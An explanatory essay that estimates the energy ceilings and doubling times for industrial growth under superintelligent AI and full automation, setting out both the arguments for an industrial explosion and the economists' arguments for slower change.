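# How superintelligent AI might transform a civilisation's energy and resources

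## How much energy a civilisation uses, and how much there is

Energy and raw materials limit what a civilisation can build, and human labour has so far largely determined how fast it obtains them. People survey the ore, dig the mine, run the smelter and wire the power station. Two possible developments, superintelligence and full automation, could change that pace. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work, such as research, design and planning. Full automation is the state in which AI and robots can do every task that human workers do, including physical work. Neither exists today, and superintelligence would not necessarily bring full automation at once, because a superintelligent system without capable robots could design a better steelworks but would still need people to build it.

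Writers disagree widely about how superintelligent AI would affect economic growth. Some expect automated factories to build more automated factories, so that industry doubles every year or faster. Others expect ordinary growth of a few per cent a year, because many steps in an economy would stay slow however clever the machines became. Others think physical limits on Earth would soon end growth, whether people or machines did the work. Still others expect industry to escape those limits by moving into space, where vast numbers of solar collectors could orbit the Sun (a Dyson swarm). Judging between these views requires a rough idea of how much energy people use now and how much is available.

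### Present use

Energy is the capacity to do work, such as lifting a load or heating a furnace, and is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. An adult's body runs on about 100 watts, and a large nuclear reactor delivers about a billion watts of electricity, or one gigawatt (GW). A thousand gigawatts make a terawatt (TW). Statisticians usually give a year's total energy instead, in exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules) or, for electricity, in terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is the energy that one terawatt delivers in an hour. Dividing a year's total by the length of a year gives the average power, so 1 EJ a year is about 32 GW and 1,000 TWh a year is about 114 GW.

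The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600 EJ, an average of 19 TW. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the International Energy Agency's (IEA) total as 655 EJ, or almost 21 TW. At least part of the gap arises because the Energy Institute leaves out fuels that aren't traded commercially, such as gathered firewood, whereas the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* includes solid bioenergy. A round figure of 20 TW lies between the two totals and is precise enough for arithmetic on this scale.

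The Energy Institute's total works out to an average of 73 billion joules per person a year, or about 2.3 kilowatts, which is roughly two dozen times the power a human body uses. The average is about 8.6 kilowatts in the United States and less than 0.9 in India. Bringing the whole world up to the American level would take a little under four times today's energy.

These totals measure primary energy, which for coal, oil, gas and nuclear power is the energy in the fuel before any engine or power station converts it. Roughly two-thirds of primary energy is lost, nearly all of it as heat, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). In its transport example, about 20 of the 105 units of energy that go in end up moving people or goods. For wind and solar power, the Energy Institute counts only the electricity produced. The total would therefore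 fall if the world replaced its engines and boilers with electric motors and heat pumps, even though it was doing the same work. This makes primary energy a rough measure of how much industry a civilisation has.

Electricity is the smaller but faster-growing part of energy use. Power stations generated 32,202 TWh in 2025, an average of 3.7 TW, according to the Energy Institute. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* gives consumption as 28,600 TWh. Consumption is lower than generation mainly because power stations use some of their own output and grids lose some while delivering it.

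Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of about 55 GW, or 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity consumption and under 0.3 per cent of its primary energy. The figure is uncertain. The Energy Institute prints a higher estimate of 788 TWh, or 90 GW, which the data firm S&P Global based on the installed capacity of data centres in 47 countries. AI accounts for only part of either total, since data centres also store files, stream video and process payments. The IEA expected the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, and its newer *World Energy Outlook* puts it at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Even then, the computers that run AI would use far less energy than the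 world's cars, furnaces and boilers.

### The ceilings

Sunlight is by far the largest flow of energy on Earth. It carries about 1,361 watts per square metre at Earth's distance from the Sun, and the planet intercepts it over a disc of about 127 million square kilometres. This gives roughly 174,000 TW, or 8,700 times what people use. Clouds, air, ice and ground reflect some 30 per cent of it back to space and the atmosphere absorbs more, so about half reaches the surface. Heat from Earth's interior adds only about 47 TW. Uranium and fusion fuels are stores rather than flows, so a civilisation could in principle draw energy from them faster than sunlight supplies it. But nearly all energy used on Earth ends as waste heat, which the planet must radiate to space.

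The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth catches less than one part in two billion of it. Nearly all the rest leaves the solar system, and only collectors in space could capture it.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy capture about 3,000-fold, and that solar power in space could raise it a further billionfold or so. The paper, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses these estimates to work out how many computer chips a civilisation could run. It puts AI chips' share of the world's electricity at perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. If that share rose 100-fold while total energy capture rose 3,000-fold, the chips would have 300,000 times as much power on Earth alone.

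A 3,000-fold rise is a generous estimate. Starting from today's 20 TW of primary energy, it gives 60,000 TW, about a third of the sunlight that strikes the planet and roughly two-thirds of what reaches the surface. Commercial solar panels convert between a fifth and a quarter of the light that falls on them into electricity, so collecting 60,000 TW would mean covering land and sea with far better devices and leaving little light for forests or crops. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, deliberately set aside human constraints, and acknowledge that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics did. Their estimate is best read as an upper limit, though even a hundredth of it would be thirty times present use.

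Astronomers have a conventional way to place a civilisation between such levels. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed to rank civilisations by the power they command, since that would affect how easily a distant observer could detect them. A Type I civilisation works on the scale of its planet, Type II on that of its star and Type III on that of its galaxy. Kardashev himself put Type I at about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to what humanity then used. The thresholds now in common use, which Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) sets out, are rounder and, for Type I, much higher: 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts. The American astronomer Carl Sagan filled the gaps between the types with a formula,

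K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. The logarithm counts the powers of ten in P, so a Type I civilisation, at 10¹⁶ watts, has K = (16 − 6)/10 = 1. For today's 20 TW, or 2 × 10¹³ watts, the logarithm is 13.3 and K is 0.73.

At 0.73, humanity has one five-hundredth of the power that Type I requires, because each tenth of a point on the scale stands for a tenfold increase in power. Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his collaborators, whose work Centauri Dreams describes, started from a value of 0.728 for 2018 and projected that humanity would reach Type I in 2371. Their projection implies that energy use would double about every 39 years.

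### Counting the doublings

A growth rate is the proportion by which a quantity rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double. A quantity that grows continuously at a rate g is multiplied by e^(gt) after t years. This factor reaches 2 when gt equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the doubling time is about 0.69/g years. At 2 per cent a year, a quantity doubles in about 35 years. To double every year, it must grow at a continuous rate of about 69 per cent, which compounds to a 100 per cent increase over the year.

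World energy use has grown sixfold over the past three-quarters of a century, according to the Energy Institute, doubling roughly every 29 years. Growth was slower from 2015 to 2025, averaging 1.4 per cent a year. At that rate, energy use would double in about 50 years.

Sunlight reaching Earth is 8,700 times the 20 TW that civilisation uses now, so energy use would have to double about 13 times to match it (2^13 is 8,192). The Sun's whole output is 19 trillion times present use, which is about 44 doublings. The table gives the time to reach each level at two constant growth rates, one close to the historical rate and one that proponents of very fast growth have in mind.

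| Level | Power (watts) | Multiple of 20 TW | Doublings | Years, doubling every 35 years | Years, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev Type I | 10¹⁶ | 500 | 9.0 | 310 | 9 |
| Solar power on Earth, estimate by Davidson and colleagues | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 3,000 | 11.6 | 400 | 12 |
| All sunlight meeting Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 8,700 | 13.1 | 460 | 13 |
| Kardashev Type II | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10¹² | 42.2 | 1,480 | 42 |
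| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 44.1 | 1,540 | 44 |

If energy use doubled every 35 years, it would reach the planetary ceiling in about 460 years and the stellar one in about 1,550. If it doubled every year, it would reach them in 13 and 44 years. Most of the growth would come at the end. After ten of the 13 doublings needed to reach the planetary ceiling, energy use would be only an eighth of the sunlight meeting Earth.

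The results depend little on the exact starting point. Starting from 19 or 21 TW instead of 20 changes the number of doublings by less than 0.1. Counting only the roughly one third of primary energy that does useful work adds about one and a half doublings, while assuming that collectors convert only a quarter of the sunlight subtracts two. The doubling time matters far more, because the total time is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time.

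The table shows how long it would take to reach each level if the doubling time stayed constant. It is not a forecast, and it is not evidence that any doubling time would stay constant or that energy use could double in a year. Doubling in the first year would mean adding 20 TW, about eighty times the increase in world energy demand in 2025, which the IEA put at 8 EJ, or about 0.25 TW.

Small parts of the energy system grow at something like the faster speed. Solar generation rose by 30 per cent in 2025, a rate that would double it in under three years. Asianet Newsable reports that the potential capacity of 93 purpose-built AI data centres tracked by the IEA grew tenfold in 24 months, doubling about every seven months. But these data centres had reached only 17 GW by September 2026, less than a thousandth of the world's energy use. Something that small can grow quickly by drawing materials,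 equipment and workers from the much larger economy around it, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

Extrapolation can fail badly even when the trend is large and well established, as it did for oil. World oil consumption grew by 7.8 per cent a year before 1973, fast enough to double about every nine years. Growth slowed to 2.2 per cent a year after that year's price shock, and a second shock in 1979 caused consumption to fall. The Energy Institute calculates that if consumption had kept growing at the pre-1973 rate, it would have reached its 2025 level by the mid-1980s.

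## The case for very fast industrial growth

An economy can build more lathes, lorries and power stations by setting aside some of its output, but it cannot increase its supply of workers this way. Populations grow by a per cent or so a year, and a child takes about two decades to become a trained adult. Writers who expect industry to double every year or faster think that the slow growth of the workforce limits the growth of everything else, and that full automation would remove this limit.

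Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made the argument in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. When a country builds more factories today, it has fewer workers for each one, so each additional factory adds less output than the one before. If machines could do the workers' jobs, the country could manufacture its labour along with everything else. It would then have a self-replicating industry, meaning a set of mines, power plants, factories and robots that can together produce another such set without human labour. If its methods stayed the same, this industry would double at regular intervals until it ran short of something nobody can manufacture, such as land, ore or the planet's capacity to shed heat.

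Very fast industrial growth doesn't require machines much cleverer than people. Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that extra intelligence might bring little, because events are so chaotic that even a far larger brain might not forecast them decades ahead much better than people do. Shulman agreed that weather forecasting has such limits. But he replied that Japan's economy is far larger than Singapore's because Japan has many times more people doing similar things, and that machine workers as good as capable humans could multiply output in the same way. Superhuman research would also speed up invention.

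### Hanson's model

The economist Robin Hanson had put a version of this argument into equations around 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, started from a standard formula for a country's output:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, K is ordinary capital such as factories and roads, and M is computers that assist people. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If β is 0.5, for example, 1 per cent more capital raises output by about half a per cent. Hanson then split labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines able to replace people. While these machines are expensive, nobody buys them and U is zero. Once they become cheap enough, investors can expand the labour force by buying more.

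Let a be the yearly growth rate of technology, h that of the population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. The economy's steady growth rate g is then

before machine labour: g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

after machine labour: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology grows by 1 per cent a year, population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 per cent. The first formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year, and the second gives 45 per cent, which doubles output in 18 months. If customers insisted that people provide some services, so that human labour kept an exponent of 0.05, output would take 27 months to double.

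Most of that speed comes from the falling price of machine workers. If that price did not fall (p = 0), the second formula would give 0.01/0.23, or 4.3 per cent, which is no faster than before. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, output would double in about 2.8 years. Copying alone achieves little in this model because Hanson assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output. He considered this conservative, since in many growth models output also doubles and copying is enough to sustain growth. More generously, he assumed that new capital appears instantly and never wears out, so his result cannot be used to estimate how long a factory takes to build.

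### From human hands to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, two of the three researchers behind the 3,000-fold estimate for solar power on Earth, describe the physical process in more detail. They use "industrial explosion" to mean very fast growth in physical production once automated factories build more automated factories. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

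Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after AI has started to speed up its own development, and to run more slowly than that earlier process. AI research happens inside computers, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, and produces plenty of records that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. The underlying technologies also improve at different speeds. AI chips double the computation they deliver per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double their efficiency in a year or less. For robots, they guess a doubling time of one to four years. Finally, a company can run millions of copies of an AI system immediately after training it, but would need years to make millions of robots after perfecting one.

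In the first of their three stages, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Shulman had described this stage in 2023 on the Dwarkesh Podcast: an untrained worker wears a headset and a phone, through which an AI system watches the job and coaches each movement. Davidson and Hadshar put the gain in output at about tenfold, the rounded product of three factors:

- Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
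- Firms become about three times as productive, because the best-run firms reach roughly that multiple of the average.
- The number of manual workers doubles as office staff, whose thinking AI has replaced, move to physical jobs.

Multiplying the three factors probably overstates the gain. Good firms are partly good because they employ good workers and own good equipment, so the first two factors overlap. The third applies better to a country where half the workforce sits in offices than to one where most people already work with their hands. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials. Shulman suggested a gain of five to ten times from similar reasoning, but noted that the estimate ignored the delay in building those tools. Even a full tenfold rise would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently human bodies can work.

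In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and the network as a whole would reproduce without any single robot needing to copy itself. Many early robots might be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies. More specialised designs would follow.

Shulman proposes reaching this stage by using the car industry, which makes over 60 million vehicles a year. He calculated that, measured by mass, the same plants could make a billion human-sized robots a year. However, mass is a poor guide to what would limit production. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), manufacturers built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and most of those could do little useful work. The world's entire current output of certain precision gears for robot joints would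 be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, one two-thousandth of Shulman's figure. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 would be plausible. They assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build robots, so their figures describe the start of the process rather than its later speed.

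Davidson and Hadshar's third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines on the scale of atoms assemble other structures. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume, so they can take in material more quickly. Bacteria show that very small self-copying systems are possible. Nobody has built artificial ones that could make a wide range of products, so this stage is far more speculative than the other two. Davidson and Hadshar say none of the stages is inevitable, since people could decide to stop, but they think the prospect of a decisive national advantage would encourage countries to continue.

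### How long the first doubling would take

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if robots did all the work, with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to direct them.

The first argument compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. At that rate, factories take about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to produce their own value. If owners reinvested all of that output continuously, the capital would grow at 48 per cent a year and double in about 1.4 years.

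Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure to a year or less. Doubling could take longer than two years because large factories often take more than a year to build and labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making capital goods. But automated plants could run day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the time by a factor of two to four.

A ratio of money values can't show that existing factories are able to make more factories, because much of what American manufacturers produce is food, medicine and fuel, and the calculation leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that supply them. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* traces purchases between all industries and also gives a doubling time of roughly a year.

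The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matched a highly productive worker might produce twice as much per hour as the average worker and work three times the hours, so its labour would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price depends on the manufacturer spreading the cost of its factory over many years. If manufacturers normally spread that cost over ten years but the industry has to double in one, they must recover all of it from that year's robots, so the factory's contribution to the price of each robot rises tenfold. With a two-year doubling time, it rises fivefold. Even if the factory accounted for the whole $100,000, each robot would then cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in two years, which almost breaks even. Builders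 would also have to put up factories in weeks to achieve a five-month doubling, probably at enormous expense. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, assuming that AI would remove the cost of human thinking, which is perhaps half of what a robot costs to make.

Shulman is more optimistic, expecting the first doublings to take less than a year and later ones to take months. He starts from robots that cost $50,000 and accepts the tenfold rise in capital costs, but thinks mass production, better designs and the removal of skilled human labour could cut costs by as much or more. The size of those savings is his judgement, and the difference between doubling in months and doubling in years depends entirely on it.

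Payback time is also a weaker guide to physical growth than it looks. The $240,000 figure assumes today's wages, which would fall as millions of robots competed for the same work. Shulman warned that the financial and physical returns would diverge. A short payback time would give investors a reason to rush to build the first robots, but how fast those robots could then build more depends on materials, machine time and construction.

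Davidson and Hadshar estimate a first doubling time of about a year in their main text, but their appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". They partly base the longer figure on solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, all of which have doubled about every two years. Like AI data centres, those industries grew inside a much larger economy, so they are weak evidence for how fast the whole economy could double. The difference matters a great deal because ten doublings would take a decade at one year each, but three decades at three years each.

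### Why later doublings might come faster

If technology stayed constant, the doubling time would too. But manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots became twice as easy to make, the same industry could build them twice as fast and its growth rate would double. They lack trustworthy data for robots, so they collect learning rates from elsewhere.

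| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Computer hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (an investment firm's figure, without raw data) | 1 |

From these they judge that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses a typical cost reduction of 20 per cent per doubling of production. At that rate, the cost halves after about three doublings, which is in the middle of the range.

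Suppose industry takes a year to double for the first time, and its growth rate doubles after every third doubling. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Industry would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of nine years at a constant rate. The next nine doublings would take about eight months. If this pattern continued, output would become infinite after six years, so the pattern must break before then.

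Davidson and Hadshar use the energy supply to estimate a limit on the number of robots. If robots ran on 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth, at 100 watts each, the planet could support 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times the number of humanoids ever built. If the growth rate doubled with every five doublings of the robot population, the population's doubling time would fall from a year to a few days by then. If it took three doublings, the time would fall to hours, and if it took one, to less than a second. No industry could double its mines and power stations in under a second, so at least the fastest of these learning rates can't hold over the whole expansion.

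The billionfold expansion is misleading because it starts from the tiny number of humanoids. Steelworks, mines and power stations already serve a 20 TW economy, so they could grow only about 500-fold, or nine doublings, before reaching the same energy limit of 10¹⁶ watts. If their growth rate doubled with every three doublings in size, their doubling time would fall eightfold, from a year to about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any kind of equipment with a slower learning rate could hold back the rest.

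The learning rates are uncertain evidence too. The figures for the whole economy, agriculture and chips are based on research spending rather than units produced, so using them assumes that research on robots would double each time the number of robots doubled. Learning curves also measure cost, and a cheaper product doesn't necessarily take less time to make. For example, cheaper concrete may take just as long to set.

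### What living things show

Shulman uses biology to judge how fast growth could eventually become, as do Davidson and Hadshar. Some cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, can double in about 12 hours, and duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in a couple of days. Davidson and Hadshar prefer the comparison with animals that have brains, since these can act on what they sense. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take doubling times of days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of industrial growth.

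Wiblin objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, and that an economy is more complex than any of them. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to the need to find food and to learn. Wild animals spend much of their energy finding food. Chickens that farmers have bred for growth, given unlimited feed, grow larger than wild adults in six weeks. People also need years to learn, but a newly built computer can receive a complete copy of a trained AI system.

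The biological examples show that the laws of physics allow complicated matter, including bodies and small brains, to double in quantity within days. They are less convincing as an upper bound on growth rates, because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design.

Biological comparisons also leave out much of what an industry has to do. Flies and rats eat sugars, fats and proteins that other organisms have already made, much as a factory might take in finished steel and chips. Duckweed and cyanobacteria build themselves from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals, but they have no brains or hands with which to manipulate the world. None of these organisms mines copper, purifies silicon or makes much besides more of itself. A self-replicating industry would have to do all of this, and its first doublings would rely on furnaces, cranes and power lines much like today's.

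## The case for slow change

The argument for an industrial explosion depends on AI and robots coming to do every task that people do, and on industry then being able to multiply quickly. Writers who expect slower change tend to dispute one of these conditions and say little about the other, and they can do so without assuming that AI will stop improving. Some doubt that full automation is near, or that it will ever be complete. Others doubt that very fast growth would follow, because even a fully automated industry would have to wait for land, permits, buildings and power lines.

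### Weak links

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. They concluded that bottlenecks could hold growth down, though growth could explode if AI took over the production of both goods and ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on that model and calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

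How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is below 1, each input is essential, and an unlimited supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose an economy combines cognitive input C, such as research and planning, with physical input P, such as manual work, machines and materials. It gives the two equal weight and starts with one unit of each. A production function with constant elasticity is then

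Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(½/C + ½/P). Output starts at 1. As C grows, ½/C shrinks towards zero, but ½/P stays at 0.5, so output can never exceed 2.

| Cognitive input | Output | Cognition's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

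The last column shows why a very large improvement can have so little effect. As cognition becomes cheap, spending moves to whatever is still scarce, so further progress in cognition affects a shrinking share of the economy.

Computers have already followed this pattern to some extent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Charles Jones's observation that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, as it had since 1870. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

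The size of the effect depends heavily on σ. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87. In the example, unlimited cognition would multiply output by 1.8 at the lower figure and by about 100 at the higher one. Neither figure is conclusive, because the elasticity between capital and labour is not the same as the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks. They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18 per cent.

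Robots would make the physical input grow as well, which computers never did. Like Shulman, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, that an economy could then expand its labour force by investing in it. In the example, if automated factories doubled both C and P every year, output would also double every year. A superintelligent system could also design better machines, which would have much the same effect as building more.

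The dispute then depends on which inputs robots cannot multiply and how badly industry needs them. Suppose that one input accounts for 5 per cent of costs and stays fixed while everything else becomes unlimited. Output could grow 20-fold if σ is 0.5, but only 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3. These increases amount to about four and two doublings respectively, whereas energy use would need 13 doublings to match the sunlight reaching Earth.

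These limits are higher if the fixed input is human labour, because people who lose other jobs can move into the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this by letting all inputs move freely between tasks. With 5 per cent of tasks left and σ at 0.5, their formula gives a 400-fold increase instead of a 20-fold one. The larger figure applies only where labour is the scarce input, because land cannot move between tasks in this way.

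Which tasks people still do also matters. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep caring for patients with dementia, running kindergartens, playing professional sport and rewiring renovated buildings for at least several decades. Only the rewiring has much to do with producing steel or electricity. The other three could slow the growth of national income while mines and power stations expanded rapidly. Erdil and Besiroglu note that energy use or chip production could grow explosively even if measured output did not.

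### How long the last tasks might take

Jones and Tonetti do not deny that full automation would bring explosive growth. Their model produces it whenever machines take over every task within a finite time. They argue that the last tasks could take a long time to automate, and they simulate two cases:

- In the slower case, machines go on improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American business since 1950. Economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075.
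- In the faster case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The model no longer describes anything real once income becomes infinite. In the slower case, growth would eventually rise towards 19 per cent a year, but this would take more than a century.

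The historical measurements behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task was in past years. They call this a "heroic measurement" and describe the paper as preliminary. If automation actually moved at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people almost disappears.

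A larger problem is that both simulations base their speed on the past, when people did most of the research. In the model, ideas speed up automation, but superintelligence never arrives suddenly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come earlier. Jones and the blogger disagree about when machines will be able to do the work, and a production function cannot resolve that.

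### Estimates built up from tasks

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) reached one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect by counting the tasks it might change. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a cost saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. For example, if AI made a tenth of the economy 20 per cent cheaper to run, productivity would rise by about 2 per cent.

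According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by roughly 0.05 per cent a year and GDP by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent in total over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, explains how he estimates the share of tasks that AI could profitably automate. One study estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and another that automation would be profitable in 23 per cent of those, which gives a share of 4.6 per cent. Combined with the productivity forecast, this share implies that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by a little over a tenth.

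This result comes mostly from the assumption that AI will profitably perform only about 5 per cent of tasks within a decade. If firms could profitably automate all the exposed tasks, the productivity gain would be more than four times as large. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same method but make different choices within it, put the gain at 0.7 percentage points a year, over ten times Acemoglu's figure. Even that gain would raise growth only from 2 per cent to 2.7 per cent, shortening the doubling time from 35 years to 26.

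According to the critical reply, Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. This objection matters a great deal for industry. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which adopts his framework, counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. That measure covers software that writes and analyses, but not robots that build robots. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore evidence against expecting a boom from tools like those of the early 2020s, but we can learn almost nothing from it about an economy in which machines do all the work.

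### From invention to use

Machines may be able to do a job for years before people allow them to do it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to arrive over decades. They distinguish four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates the first three stages with language models, an AI code editor, and individuals using that editor to make simple apps.

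Each stage has its own limits on speed, and better AI removes only some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor found that institutions predicting crime, insurance claims or child maltreatment mostly still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason, because a complicated model can fail in ways its developers did not foresee. In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious. They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, arguing that a better design does not overcome obstacles outside the system.

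Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve, are more hopeful. They think generative AI will raise productivity and make research more efficient, but they too warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies.

Critics reply that earlier technologies left people other work to do. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* observes that when engines replaced muscle, people turned to work that used their brains, and that it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brains as well. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that organisations adopt AI slowly where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's effects.

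Full automation would weaken some of these limits much more than others. A new factory staffed by machines would have no employees to retrain or old routines to change, and its owners could build it alongside existing plants instead of converting them. But it would still need planning permission, a grid connection and customers willing to trust its products. Mistakes in power grids, chemical works and mines can also kill people, so the evidence about safety applies especially to these industries.

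Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it, and decline to predict anything beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today. Their evidence shows how slowly human institutions take up new tools, but not how fast an industry without human workers could grow if institutions allowed it to.

### Earlier energy transitions

Energy use has also changed slowly, as the energy scholar Vaclav Smil has documented in detail. In Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, he finds that coal supplied 5 per cent of the world's fuel energy in about 1840 and still only half in 1900. Penn State's *Energy Transitions* and Energy Skeptic's *A transition from fossil fuels to renewables could take a century* draw on his figures for oil and natural gas.

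| Fuel | Change in share of world energy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 5% to 50% | 50–60 years |
| Oil | Start of commercial production (1860s) to 10% | about 50 years |
| Oil | 10% to 25% | about 30 years |
| Natural gas | Start of commercial production (around 1900) to 10% | about 50 years |
| Natural gas | 10% to 25% | about 40 years |

Countries also changed at very different times. Fossil fuels overtook wood and charcoal in France in 1875 and in the United States in 1885, but not until 1930 in the Soviet Union, 1965 in China and the late 1970s in India. Penn State attributes much of this to infrastructure. A new fuel is of little use until people have built the wells, pipelines, ports and engines it needs, and owners of existing equipment have good reason to keep running what they have.

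Our World in Data replies that future transitions need not be slow just because past ones were. Coal generated nearly two-thirds of the United Kingdom's electricity in 1990, just under a third in 2010 and around 1 per cent a decade later. This shows that one rich country can abandon a fuel quickly. It is weaker evidence that a country can expand its energy supply quickly, since closing a power station takes much less time than doubling the supply.

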